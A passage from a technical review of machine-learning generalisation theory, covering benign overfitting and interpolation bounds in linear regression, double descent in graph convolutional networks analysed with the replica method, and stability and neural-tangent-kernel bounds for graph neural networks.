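r_k = (Σ λᵢ) / λ_{k+1},  R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the sums run over i > k. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times m. Up to constant factors, the cost of fitting the noise is

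σ² ( k*/m + m/R_{k*} )

If k* is a sizeable fraction of m, overfitting adds at least a constant times σ² to the risk. In the example, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is a million, so the formula gives 0.01 + 0.001. If 2,000 weak features shared the same total variance, m/R_{k*} would be 0.5 and the overfitting would no longer be harmless. The theorem's lower bound matches its upper bound up to constants, so the minimum-norm solution overfits harmlessly in this setting only when both k*/m and m/R_{k*} are small.

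The total variance of the weak directions must also stay small relative to m, because otherwise they shrink the signal too much. With ten times the variance, the strong weights in the example would be half their correct size. Meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. If the data have infinitely many dimensions and λ_k = k^(−α) (ln(k + 1))^(−β), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain in a finite space with many more dimensions than examples, where a small amount of equal variance in every direction is enough.

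Bartlett and colleagues suggest that deep networks may need similar conditions, but their theorem assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent components, which isn't true of features computed by a network. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when some other norms are minimised, benign overfitting can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

### Bounds that use only the learned model

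The variances λᵢ belong to the unknown distribution, so a practical bound would have to work without them. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* shows that a large family of bounds cannot do this. Bartlett and Long consider any bound on the error above the noise floor that depends only on the learned model, the number of examples and the confidence level, whether or not it is derived from uniform convergence. The bound must hold for all distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian, and it must not grow by more than a constant factor when the sample size at most doubles.

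The proof constructs two situations that produce the same learned models. It starts from a Gaussian distribution with one high-variance direction and about m² directions of very low variance, where overfitting is benign.

1. Draw 2m inputs from this distribution and put them on a fixed list. New examples now come only from the list, with fresh label noise each time. Train on about 1.39m examples. On average half of the list never appears in the training set, 35% appears exactly once and 15% appears more than once.
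2. For an input that appears once, the model reproduces its noisy label exactly. A new label for the same input has its own noise, so the expected squared error there is twice the noise variance, when the best rule would achieve half of that. The model's error is therefore above the noise floor by at least about 0.35 times the noise variance.
3. The minimum-norm solution depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label for each. There are about m distinct inputs.
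4. Now replace the list with the original Gaussian distribution, so that no input ever repeats, and let each label be an average over a random number of noisy labels, with the same frequencies as in the list. A training set of about m such examples has the same distribution as the distinct inputs and averaged labels from the list. The learned models therefore have the same distribution too.

In the list situation, a valid bound must be at least a constant. The formula can't distinguish the two situations, so it is usually just as large for the Gaussian data, although the true error above the noise floor there is at most of order 1/√m. The growth condition accounts for the difference between 1.39m and m examples. Bartlett and Long conclude that for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

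This objection is stronger than Nagarajan and Kolter's, which applies only to two-sided bounds. Here the bound fails to guarantee low test error even for a model that has it. Intuitively, harmless overfitting requires new inputs to differ from the training inputs, and we can't tell from the learned weights whether they will.

### Norm bounds for models that fit exactly

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, rescue part of the classical approach. They extend the idea of Zhou and colleagues, who covered only functions with zero training error, to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every weight vector w that fits the data exactly and has length at most B satisfies

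R(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · T / m

where T is the average squared length of an input and γ shrinks to zero as m grows. B must be at least the length of the true weight vector. Older theory gives nearly the same formula with a large constant in front. For ordinary purposes a constant would not matter, but here the right answer is the noise floor itself, so a bound that is twice too large can't show that overfitting is harmless.

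Bartlett and Long's theorem does not rule this out. Koehler and colleagues explain that the bounds it excludes can't use the fact that the training error is zero, and that they limit the error above the noise floor instead of the whole gap. Their own theorem also only has to hold for Gaussian inputs, which never repeat.

For the first regression example, with σ² = 1 and b² = 5, Hastie and colleagues' formula for the length of the weights gives a leading term of 5 + g/(g − 1) in the bound. This is 16 at g = 1.1, 7 at g = 2 and 6.1 at g = 10, while the actual test errors, including the noise, are 11.5, 4.5 and 5.6. Both fall steeply after the peak, but the bound stays above 6, the error from predicting zero, and keeps falling after the test error has started to rise again.

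The bound does better when overfitting is benign. Koehler and colleagues also prove that the minimum-norm solution is short in that case, and a refined version of their bound then becomes, apart from correction factors that tend to 1,

R(w) ≤ ( σ + |β| · sqrt(T₂/m) )²

where T₂ is the total variance of the weak directions. In the example with a million weak features it gives 1.73. This is well above the true 1.02 but below the 2 from predicting zero, and it approaches the noise floor as T₂/m shrinks. The result covers every short weight vector that fits the data, so it supports the view that small norm is what matters and not some other property of the minimum-norm solution.

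However, the guarantee is far from practical. The correction factors contain a constant that the proof shows is at most 66. With that value and ten strong directions, the theorem applies only when there are more than 100,000 examples. Koehler and colleagues suspect that a similar bound holds well beyond Gaussian data, but they do not prove it.

### Counting effective parameters

Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that double descent is partly a product of what people plot on the horizontal axis. In Belkin and colleagues' random forests, for example, the model first grows by adding leaves to each decision tree, then by averaging more trees once each tree fits the training data exactly. Extra leaves let the model fit noise, whereas averaging smooths it out, so test error peaks where the axis switches from adding leaves to adding trees.

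Their remedy is to count effective parameters. Many models predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, and for these the effective number of parameters is m times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. A model that always predicts the mean label has one effective parameter, and a model that copies the label of the nearest training example has m.

For minimum-norm regression with independent features, this number can be read off the noise term in the formula above. Let e be the number of effective parameters per example. Beyond the threshold e = 1/(g − 1), so it falls as features are added: it is 10 at g = 1.1, 1 at g = 2 and 0.11 at g = 10. In terms of e, the error becomes

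b²/(1 + e) + σ² e

This is an ordinary U-shaped curve. The model misses most of the signal when it has few effective parameters and fits the noise when it has many. For b² = 5 and σ² = 1, the error is lowest at e ≈ 1.24, where it is 3.5. Adding features beyond the threshold moves the model along this curve from right to left, which produces the second descent and then a slow rise.

The argument is convincing for models of this kind, and it restores the textbook trade-off between fit and complexity. It helps the classical bounds less, because the effective number of parameters depends on the training inputs, the learning rule and the inputs at which the model predicts. This number is therefore not a property of the hypothesis class and cannot be computed from the architecture alone. Extending it to deep networks also requires an approximation, because their predictions are not a fixed weighted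 sum of the training labels.

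## Double descent in graph neural networks

By 2020 researchers had documented double descent in many kinds of network, but not in those that label the nodes of a single graph. Cheng Shi, Liming Pan, Hong Hu and Ivan Dokmanić found it in these networks. Their paper *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* (final version 2024) also calculates the exact test risk of a simple GCN on a random graph. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) credits them with the first study of double descent in graph learning.

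### Varying the number of labels

Oono and Suzuki, who study oversmoothing, had speculated that GNNs regularise themselves and so suppress the double descent peak. Shi and colleagues found that regularisation often does flatten the peak. They also looked for it by varying τ = m/n, the share of nodes with labels, instead of the size of the model, because there is no single way to add parameters to a GNN. Extra layers, for example, also bring oversmoothing. Varying τ allows the same test for every architecture. The physicists who found double descent around 1990 had also plotted error against the amount of data.

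Let γ be the number of nodes per feature. A one-layer GCN has one weight per feature for each class it scores, so γτ is the number of labels per weight, the inverse of the ratio g in linear regression. The interpolation threshold is at γτ = 1, where there are as many labels as features.

| Graph | Nodes | Features | γ | Homophily (0 to 1) | Share of labels at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
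| Cora | 2,708 | 1,433 | 1.89 | 0.83 | 53% |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 2,089 | 2.49 | 0.22 | 40% |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 2,325 | 0.98 | 0.25 | out of reach |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 3,703 | 0.90 | 0.72 | out of reach |
| Texas | 183 | 1,703 | 0.11 | 0.06 | out of reach |

Citeseer, like Cora, is a citation network. Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of linked Wikipedia pages, and Texas is a network of linked web pages from a university. The usual experiment on Cora uses 140 labels, about a tenth of the number at the threshold, which may be another reason nobody had seen a peak.

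### Experiments on real graphs

Shi and colleagues trained four networks on Cora, Chameleon and Texas. The first had one layer, no nonlinearity and a squared loss. The second had two layers with ReLU, the third added dropout, and the fourth also replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy. They averaged every result over ten random choices of labelled nodes.

On Cora, the one-layer network clearly showed double descent in both test risk and accuracy. With two layers, test risk still peaked, but accuracy rose almost steadily with more labels. On Texas, the one-layer network's accuracy fell almost steadily with more labels, and strong regularisation helped.

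Noise made the double descent peak stronger. When Shi and colleagues replaced 30% of Cora's links with random ones and randomised 30% of the feature matrix's entries, test risk showed double descent even with dropout. On Chameleon, they replaced 0% to 100% of the links in steps of 20%. A one-layer GCN showed double descent on the original graph, while stronger networks showed it only on noisy graphs, and less sharply. The strongest was FSGNN (Feature Selection GNN), which learns how much weight to give several kinds of neighbourhood average.

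Shi and colleagues also tried four other popular architectures on Citeseer, including graph attention networks, which learn how much each neighbour should count. Test risk again rose and fell, but accuracy showed no clear double descent. So the effect is widespread in the loss but much weaker in accuracy, at least for the networks people normally use. The training procedure also favoured overfitting, because they ran 10,000 steps and kept the weights with the lowest training loss, whereas practitioners usually stop when validation error starts to rise.

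### A random graph with two weak signals

The theory uses the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) with two communities of equal size and labels of +1 and −1. If d is the average number of neighbours, two nodes have a link with probability

(d + λ√d)/n in the same community, and (d − λ√d)/n in different communities.

The number λ measures the signal in the graph. With d = 30 and λ = 1, a typical node has about 18 neighbours in its own community and 12 in the other. With λ = 3, it has about 23 and 7. A negative λ makes the graph heterophilic.

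A second parameter, μ, sets the strength of the signal in the features. Node i has the features √(μ/n) · yᵢu plus Gaussian noise, where yᵢ is its label and u is a random direction that the network isn't given. With μ = 1 and γ = 5, someone who knew u could classify 67% of the nodes correctly from their features alone.

The number of features grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while λ, μ and γ stay fixed. Many other studies of the CSBM let the signals grow with the graph until the classes separate perfectly. Shi and colleagues argue that weak signals are closer to real problems, where learning is possible but not trivial.

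The network is a GCN with one layer and no nonlinearity. Its outputs are AXw, or (A + cI)Xw if each node has a self-loop of strength c. Ridge regression chooses w to minimise the average squared error on the labelled nodes plus (r/n)|w|², where r is the strength of the penalty. There is an explicit formula for the best w, but it is hard to average over the random graph and the random features because the formula contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on both.

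### The replica method

Shi and colleagues borrow a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. They treat the training loss as an energy and give every weight vector w a probability proportional to exp(−β × energy). As β grows, the probability concentrates on the ridge solution. Dividing by a constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When they add a small multiple of the test loss to the energy, the change in ln Z gives the test risk.

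One therefore needs the average of ln Z over random graphs and features, which is usually intractable. The average of Zᵏ for a whole number k is easier, because Zᵏ describes k copies, or replicas, of the network that share one graph and one set of features. The replica method works out a formula for whole numbers k and then lets k go to 0, using the identity

average of ln Z = limit of (1/k) · ln(average of Zᵏ) as k → 0

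For example, suppose ln Z has a normal distribution with mean a and variance s². The average of Zᵏ is then exp(ka + k²s²/2). Its logarithm divided by k is a + ks²/2, which tends to the correct answer, a, as k tends to 0.

The identity is correct, but a formula derived for whole numbers is not guaranteed to hold near 0. The calculation also assumes that all the copies are interchangeable, which is reasonable here because the ridge loss has a single minimum. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes the method as non-rigorous but remarkably successful. Mathematicians have proved several of the method's predictions, most notably for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a magnet.

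The entries of A are zeros and ones, which complicates the average. Shi and colleagues replace A with a matrix of Gaussian numbers that have variance 1/n and a mean of λ/n for two nodes in the same community and −λ/n otherwise. The network only uses sums over many neighbours, which are nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. They conjecture that the replacement leaves the training risk, test risk and accuracy unchanged for large graphs, as long as the average degree keeps growing but more slowly than n. The replica calculation supports this for the one-layer network, while the evidence for networks that average over neighbours several times is numerical. In simulations of the one-layer network, the difference in risk between the two matrices shrank roughly as 1/√n.

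### The formula for the test risk

Without a penalty and without self-loops, the test risk is

R = γτ(γ + μ) / ( (γτ − 1)(γ + λ²(μ + 1) + μ) )

as long as γτ is above 1. With a Gaussian matrix in place of A, one can also reach this formula from ordinary regression theory, which shows where each part comes from.

1. Fix the features X. Each labelled node contributes its own row of A, multiplied by X. The rows are independent, so the inputs to the regression are independent draws from two Gaussian clouds, one for each label, with opposite centres.
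2. The squared distance of each centre from the origin, relative to the noise, is s² = λ²(1 + μ)/(γ + μ). The fraction (1 + μ)/(γ + μ) is the share of the label vector that a linear function of the features can reproduce over the whole graph. It is 1/3 for γ = 5 and μ = 1.
3. The best linear rule for two such clouds has a squared error of 1/(1 + s²), which equals (γ + μ)/(γ + λ²(μ + 1) + μ). This is 0.75 for λ = 1.
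4. Least squares has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels, which multiplies the error by labels/(labels − weights), or γτ/(γτ − 1).

The factor in step 4 also produces the peak in linear regression, where fitting the labels near the threshold requires very large weights.

The table gives values for γ = 5 and μ = 1, where the threshold is at τ = 0.2. Always predicting zero has a risk of 1.

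| Share labelled, τ | Risk, λ = 1 | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Risk, λ = 3 | Accuracy, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 15.75 | 53% | 5.25 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 56% | 1.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 65% | 0.33 | 93% |

For λ = 1, the network needs labels for 80% of the nodes to match the risk of predicting zero, but at that point it classifies 65% of the nodes correctly. Shi and colleagues show that its outputs on unlabelled nodes are normally distributed around a mean with the correct sign. For nodes labelled +1, the mean stays at 0.25 while the standard deviation falls from 3.9 to 0.66 as the labelled fraction τ rises from 0.21 to 0.8. At the threshold, the standard deviation is infinite and accuracy falls to 50%.

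The formula doesn't cover τ below 0.2, where several weight vectors fit the labels exactly and the minimum-norm one is used. Shi and colleagues computed that part of the curve numerically with a tiny penalty. The predictions matched simulations on graphs of 5,000 nodes on both sides of the peak.

A bound based on the size of the hypothesis class can't have this shape, because it falls as the number of labels rises towards half the nodes. In this example, the bound of Esser and colleagues would keep falling through the peak in test error.

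### What changes the shape of the curve

Without a penalty, λ only scales the risk curve. A graph with λ = 3 has a third of the risk of one with λ = 1 at every τ, and the peak stays at the same τ. The formula contains λ², so a heterophilic graph has the same risk as a homophilic one of the same strength, and only the sign of the trained weights changes. If λ = 0, the risk is never below 1 even with excellent features, because the network replaces each node's features with a sum over random neighbours.

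With a small penalty, λ also changes the shape of the test risk curve. For r = 0.02, γ = 2 and μ = 1, the test risk on a very noisy graph rises as soon as the first labels are added. When λ is large, it falls first and then rises towards the peak. Shi and colleagues also fixed τ and varied the number of features per node, which is closer to the usual plot of double descent. The peak was prominent when the graph signal was weak, but on a strongly homophilic graph the test risk fell steadily as the model grew.

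A large penalty removes the peak. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2024), in *Asymptotic generalization error of a single-layer graph convolutional network*, extended the calculation to any convex loss and found that accuracy on the CSBM was highest when the penalty was as large as possible. The weights then shrink towards zero, but classification depends only on the sign of the output. The weights point in the direction of the sum of the labelled nodes' smoothed features, each multiplied by the sign of its node's label. Computing this sum requires no matrix inverse, so no term diverges at the threshold. In the example above, their formula for this limit gives an accuracy of 62% at τ = 0.21 for λ = 1, against 53% without a penalty. For λ = 3 it gives 93% against 63%. Double descent in this model therefore results from too little regularisation, as it does in linear regression with independent features.

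Texas has 183 nodes and 1,703 features, so γτ would be only 0.11 even with every page labelled, and no peak appears within the range. Accuracy falls steadily for a related reason. The smoothed features SX have only 183 rows, so their rank is at most 183, and the network behaves as if it had at most 183 weights. As τ approaches 1, the number of labels approaches this effective number of weights, and the spread of the outputs grows. The error climbs towards a peak at τ = 1, where no nodes are left to label. Shi and colleagues found the same steady decline in accuracy in a simulated graph with γ = 0.1.

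### Negative self-loops

Many GCNs give every node a self-loop, which adds the node's own features to its neighbours'. This helps on homophilic graphs but hurts on heterophilic ones, where the two partly cancel. Suppose the neighbours' average is centred at −0.6 times the centre of the node's own class. Adding the node's own features, centred at 1, leaves a signal of 0.4, while subtracting them gives −1.6 with the same amount of noise. Subtracting therefore makes the signal four times as strong, and the trained weights can correct the sign.

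In the theory, a negative c gives a much lower test risk when λ is negative. Shi and colleagues tested this on Chameleon and Squirrel with a two-layer ReLU GCN of 128 hidden units. Removing the usual self-loop raised accuracy on both graphs, and the best self-loop strength was between −0.5 and −1. They also added filters with a self-loop of −0.5 to FSGNN, the strongest network on these graphs at the time. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over different node splits.

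| Network | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, no self-loop | 75.81 ± 1.69 | 67.19 ± 1.48 |
| GCN, best negative self-loop | 76.29 ± 1.22 | 68.62 ± 2.13 |
| FSGNN | 78.27 ± 1.28 | 74.10 ± 1.89 |
| FSGNN with negative self-loops | 78.96 ± 1.05 | 74.34 ± 1.21 |

All four changes are improvements, but each is smaller than the standard deviation, so the table only modestly supports negative self-loops. Removing the positive self-loop gives better evidence that the theory carries over, because it shows on both graphs that the standard design is wrong for heterophilic data.

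Duranthon and Zdeborová derived a best self-loop strength close to 1/λ, for an adjacency matrix that has been centred and divided by roughly √d. A node's own features should therefore get more weight when the graph is noisier, and by symmetry the self-loop should be negative when λ is negative. The rule also held for λ between 0.5 and 4 when they used photographs of clothing as the node features of an artificial graph, so it doesn't seem to depend on Gaussian features.

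### Other losses and more rounds of averaging

The peak depends on the squared loss. Duranthon and Zdeborová found that, without a penalty, squared loss always brings accuracy down to 50% at γτ = 1. Accuracy falls less with the logistic and hinge losses, and their threshold moves with λ and c. For these losses, the relevant event is when a linear rule can separate the labelled nodes, not when it can fit them exactly, and a stronger signal makes separation possible with fewer weights. With a well-chosen penalty, all three losses gave nearly the same accuracy. Their formulas also agree with Shi and colleagues' result for the unregularised case, but both groups used the replica method, so the agreement is mostly a check on the algebra.

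Because they know the distribution of the data, they can compare the GCN with the best accuracy any method could reach. The comparison is unflattering. For large λ, the GCN's error rate falls roughly as exp(−κλ²), where

κ = (1 + μ) / (2(1 + γ + μ))

This is at most 1/2, and 1/7 in the example with γ = 5 and μ = 1. The best possible method has κ = 1. Tuning the penalty, loss and self-loop does not close the gap.

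No method without labels can detect the communities when λ² + μ²/γ is below 1. Shi and colleagues show that with a small share of labels, even a one-layer GCN can detect them below this threshold.

The main limitation is the single round of averaging. In *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025), Duranthon and Zdeborová extend the calculation to any number K of rounds, with one trained weight vector at the end. Two rounds are enough to reach κ = 1. At moderate signal strengths, more rounds improve accuracy further, but only if the residual connections, which pass each node's current representation on to the next round, grow stronger in proportion to K. Otherwise the network oversmooths. If the residual connections are scaled this way, the penalty is large and the network treats links as two-way, accuracy in the limit of infinitely many rounds is close to the best possible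 over a wide range of signals.

### Graphs that disagree with the features

In the CSBM, the features and the links always follow the same two communities, which need not be true of real data. If the features followed an unrelated division, they would help no more than pure noise, and the error of the best linear rule in the example would rise from 0.75 to 0.83.

Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, start from a fixed graph instead of a random one. Like Martirosyan and colleagues, they split the features into smooth and rough patterns on the graph (its eigenvectors), and they do the same for the targets. Their result covers GCNs, networks based on PageRank and idealised attention networks, as long as the output is linear in the trained weights. Let t be the strength of a pattern in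 the target, a its strength after the network's filter, and v the noise variance divided by the number of labels. If all directions of the true weights are equally likely, their error formula simplifies to a sum over patterns of

(v a² + v² t) / (a + v)²

The error is lowest when a = t. For t = 1 and v = 0.1, the error is 0.09 for a pattern that the filter leaves at full strength, 0.28 for one that it weakens to a = 0.1, and 1 for one that it removes. With ten times as many labels, the error for the weakened pattern falls to 0.02, but the error for the removed one is still 1.

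This distinction helps explain why a GCN's accuracy can recover as a graph becomes more heterophilic, even though GCNs suppress patterns that switch sign across links. When Ayday and colleagues added links between different classes to Cora, accuracy fell at first and then recovered. A GCN's filter completely removes the roughest possible pattern, but the extra links changed the graph so that even its roughest pattern kept some strength. With little noise, the regression can then amplify what is left.

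They also built a graph with perfect homophily on which a GCN does no better than guessing. It consists of two separate copies of Cora, and each node's label is the copy it belongs to. If the copies have identical features, every node has a twin with the same features and neighbourhood but a different label, and a GCN must give both the same output. With random features, the GCN does well because the features distinguish the two copies, even though they carry no information about the label.

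To detect such cases, Ayday and colleagues measure how much of the labels cannot be expressed as a linear function of SX. On Cora and Citeseer this misalignment is low and GCNs do well. On a graph of Wikipedia pages with high misalignment, a model that takes the graph and the features as separate inputs, without multiplying them, does much better than a GCN. Popular benchmarks thus favour GCNs, as does the CSBM.

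Ayday and colleagues' formula has no interpolation peak because they assume that the labelled nodes' features have the same covariance as those of the whole graph. This rules out the nearly singular training sets that cause double descent. The assumption is reasonable when there are many more labels than features, but Shi and colleagues' formula is needed when the two numbers are close.

### Networks with nonlinearities

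All these formulas are for networks that are linear in their trained weights. This is less restrictive for graphs than for images, since the output still depends on the product of the links and the features, and GCNs without activations are often as accurate as nonlinear ones. Training only one set of weights is a more serious restriction, because the network never learns its own features.

The random graphs are also denser than many real ones. The Gaussian replacement needs a large average degree, but papers in Citeseer have fewer than three links on average. The CSBM gives all nodes about the same number of neighbours, unlike citation networks or web pages. Shi and colleagues' experiments show that the qualitative pattern persists despite these differences, but not that the formula would predict the height of the peak on a real graph.

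Nobody has yet closed these gaps. In their 2026 survey, Ayday and colleagues name characterising the error of a trained nonlinear GNN on a sparse, partially labelled CSBM as the central open problem. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists also lack a complete account of double descent in ordinary nonlinear deep networks, though they can describe it rigorously in linear regression, random features and kernel methods.

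One possible route is to study extremely wide GNNs, whose training theorists can approximate with a kernel method, a linear model on fixed features. The existing proofs of this approximation let the width go to infinity on a graph of fixed size, while the results for growing graphs keep the width fixed. An error formula for large graphs would need the width and graph size to grow together.

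## Explanations based on how the network is trained

A bound based on the hypothesis class covers every function the architecture can compute. Training reaches few of them, because gradient descent starts from small random weights, takes a limited number of steps and follows the gradient of the loss on the training data. However, gradient descent can also fit random labels, so the set of functions it can reach is still very rich. An explanation based on training therefore has to show why the function reached on real data generalises.

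### Stability

Suppose we train a network twice, on training sets that differ in one example. If the two networks have nearly the same loss on every input, neither can have memorised much about that example, and the generalisation gap is small.

A training algorithm is β-uniformly stable if removing any one example from any training set changes the expected loss on any input by at most β. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. Swapping an unseen example into the training set turns its test loss into a training loss, so the expected gap is also at most 2β. Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

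gap ≤ 2β + (4mβ + M) · sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

Here M is the largest possible loss. The bound shrinks to zero only if β falls faster than 1/√m. With 140 labelled papers from Cora, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 1 only if β is below about 0.015.

Verma and Zhang then bound β for a one-layer GCN trained on one example at a time. They compare two copies of the network that start from the same weights and see the same examples in the same order, except for the one that differs. On most steps the copies see the same example, and the distance between their weights grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηc₂λ². Here η is the learning rate, λ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the diffusion matrix S, and c₂ depends on the loss and the activation function. About one step in m uses the example that differs, which adds a little to the distance. The distance therefore grows like a bank balance with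 regular deposits and compound interest. After T steps

β ≤ (η c₁ λ² / m) · Σₜ (1 + η c₂ λ²)^(t−1)

where t runs from 1 to T and c₁ is another constant.

The bound is tighter with normalisation. For the star with 491 outer nodes, the largest eigenvalue of A + I is about 23, so with η = 0.01 and c₂ = 1 the distance can grow 6.4-fold at every step. With the usual normalised S, λ is 1 and the factor is 1.01. Averaging over neighbours by row doesn't give the same guarantee, although Verma and Zhang say it is equally safe because its eigenvalues are also bounded. The row-averaging matrix isn't symmetric, so their theorem depends on its largest singular value, which is at least 22 for the same star.

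Liao and colleagues object that the bound grows as λ^(2T), so on many graphs it rises for as long as training continues and cannot explain why trained networks generalise. They take λ from the unnormalised matrix D − A, where D lists the nodes' degrees, whereas Verma and Zhang take it from whichever matrix the network uses. The objection holds even if that λ is 1 and λ^(2T) does not grow, because λ^(2T) is shorthand and the exact bound contains powers of 1 + ηc₂λ², which exceeds 1 for any nonlinear activation. If both constants and λ are 1 and η = 0.01, the bound for 140 papers becomes vacuous after 114 steps, less than one pass through the labels. At the learning rate of 1 that Verma and Zhang used in their experiments, it becomes vacuous at the second step.

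Verma and Zhang's measurements on three citation networks support the predicted ranking of the matrices but not the predicted growth over time. The gap between training and test loss was much larger with A + I than with normalised matrices, and so was the distance between two networks trained on sets that differed in one node. But the gap levelled off after a while, and Verma and Zhang accept that their bound is pessimistic. Their proof also excludes ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero.

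*Deeper Insights into Deep Graph Convolutional Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to deep GCNs. Its growth factor also contains the squared norm of the whole feature matrix. With one hidden layer on Cora, feature vectors of length 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and every other constant set to 1, the distance between the two copies can grow 137-fold at each step.

They also trained five-layer GCNs for 200 steps with two choices of S. On Cora, the usual normalisation gave S a largest singular value of 1 and a loss gap of 1.35, while a row-normalised version gave 4.7 and 1.80. The gap rose by a third, but the corresponding factor in their simplified bound rises more than 10^1350-fold.

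Yang and colleagues conclude that extra layers can widen the generalisation gap. They report that Cong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, using a transductive definition of stability under which deeper GNNs are more stable. Both conclusions come from upper bounds, which don't determine how depth affects the actual gap.

Uniform stability must also hold for every training set, including one with random labels, and better constants can't fix this weakness. If a network is trained until it fits random two-class labels, its expected generalisation gap on them is 0.5, so β is at least 0.25. The guarantee for the same procedure on true labels is then no better than 0.5. Early stopping can avoid this, but a bound for long training needs data-dependent stability.

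### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Another approach is to simplify training until its result has a formula. Let u be the vector of a network's outputs on the training examples and y the vector of labels. If gradient descent minimises the squared error in very small steps, the outputs change over time according to

du/dt = −H (u − y)

The entry H_ij measures how much a small change in the weights that raises the output on example j also raises the output on example i. H generally changes during training, but in a very wide network each weight barely moves, so H stays almost constant. With random starting weights, H also approaches a fixed matrix Θ as the width grows. Θ is called the neural tangent kernel, and it depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels.

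The trained network then behaves like kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples. The prediction for a new input is k·Θ⁻¹y, where k lists its similarities to the training examples, Θ contains the training examples' similarities to each other, and y lists their labels. Suppose two training examples have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other, and their labels are 1 and −1. Then Θ⁻¹y is (2, −2), and a new input with similarities 0.9 and 0.4 gets the prediction 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. Kernel regression is also a linear model on fixed features, so gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution.

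Du, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out Θ for GNNs that classify whole graphs. They compute a similarity for every pair of nodes in two graphs, update it layer by layer from the similarities of the nodes' neighbours, and add up the results. Their bound on the test loss is, up to a constant factor,

sqrt( yᵀΘ⁻¹y · tr Θ ) / m + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / m )

where tr Θ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Unlike a Rademacher bound for the whole class, this one depends on the labels. In the example with two training examples, yᵀΘ⁻¹y is 4 for the labels (1, −1) but only 1.33 for (1, 1), because similar examples should have similar labels. If the labels are random, the average of yᵀΘ⁻¹y multiplied by tr Θ is at least m², so the first term is typically about 1 or more. The bound is therefore vacuous for random labels, as it should be, and can still be small for real ones.

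Du and colleagues prove that the first term of the bound is small for a simple one-layer GNN if each graph's label is a sum over its nodes of certain smooth functions of the node's neighbourhood. For example, if all graphs have the same size and the label is the average over nodes of a linear score whose weight vector has length 1, the first term is 2/√m, or 0.03 for 4,500 training graphs, ignoring constants. Real labels may not have this form, and their experiments measure accuracy, not the value of the bound.

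The table compares their kernel with GIN, a trained GNN that sums over neighbours, and with an older kernel that counts 1-WL colours. PTC and NCI1 are datasets of chemical compounds. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, over ten splits of the data.

| Dataset | Neural tangent kernel | GIN | 1-WL kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 83.6 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| IMDB-B | 76.9 | 75.1 | 73.8 |
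| PTC | 67.9 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| NCI1 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| PROTEINS | 75.6 | 76.2 | 75.0 |

The kernel beat every competitor on four of seven datasets, although most of the margins were smaller than the variation between splits. It also shared trends with trained GNNs, such as doing better on social networks when it summed over neighbours instead of averaging. A network with fixed features can thus do as well as a trained GNN on these datasets. None of them has more than 5,000 graphs, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger datasets.

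### Normalisation, depth and skip connections

*Analysis of Convolutions, Non-linearity and Depth in Graph Neural Networks* (Sabanayagam, Esser and Ghoshdastidar, 2022) derives the kernel for labelling the nodes of one graph and applies it to a random graph with two communities, in which some nodes are more active than others. The probability that two nodes link is proportional to the product of their activity levels, multiplied by p if they are in the same community and by q if they are not. The paper simplifies further by replacing the random links with their probabilities and giving the nodes features that carry no information about the communities.

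For a GCN with d hidden layers, no nonlinearity and equally active nodes, the similarity of two nodes is proportional to 1 + r^(2d+2) if they share a community and 1 − r^(2d+2) if they don't, where r = (p − q)/(p + q). The table uses p = 0.02 and q = 0.005, so r = 0.6. The last column compares how fast gradient descent learns the difference between the communities with how fast it learns a value shared by all nodes.

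| Hidden layers | Similarity, same community | Similarity, different communities | Community difference learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 8 times more slowly |
| 2 | 1.047 | 0.953 | 21 times |
| 4 | 1.006 | 0.994 | 165 times |
| 8 | 1.0001 | 0.9999 | 9,800 times |

This explains why the accuracy of plain GCNs falls with depth. The community signal never vanishes completely at a finite depth, and kernel regression could still recover it with exact link probabilities. In a real graph, however, random variation in the links can easily hide a difference of 0.02%.

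If activity levels vary, the usual symmetric normalisation multiplies the similarity of each pair of nodes by the square root of the product of their activities. Two quiet nodes from the same community can then have a lower similarity than two busy nodes from different communities. Row normalisation removes this factor, and Sabanayagam and colleagues find that it also tends to give trained GCNs higher accuracy on Cora. Symmetric normalisation has the advantage in a graph with a busy core and a quiet periphery but no communities, because the row-normalised kernel is then the same for every pair of nodes, while the symmetric one still varies with activity.

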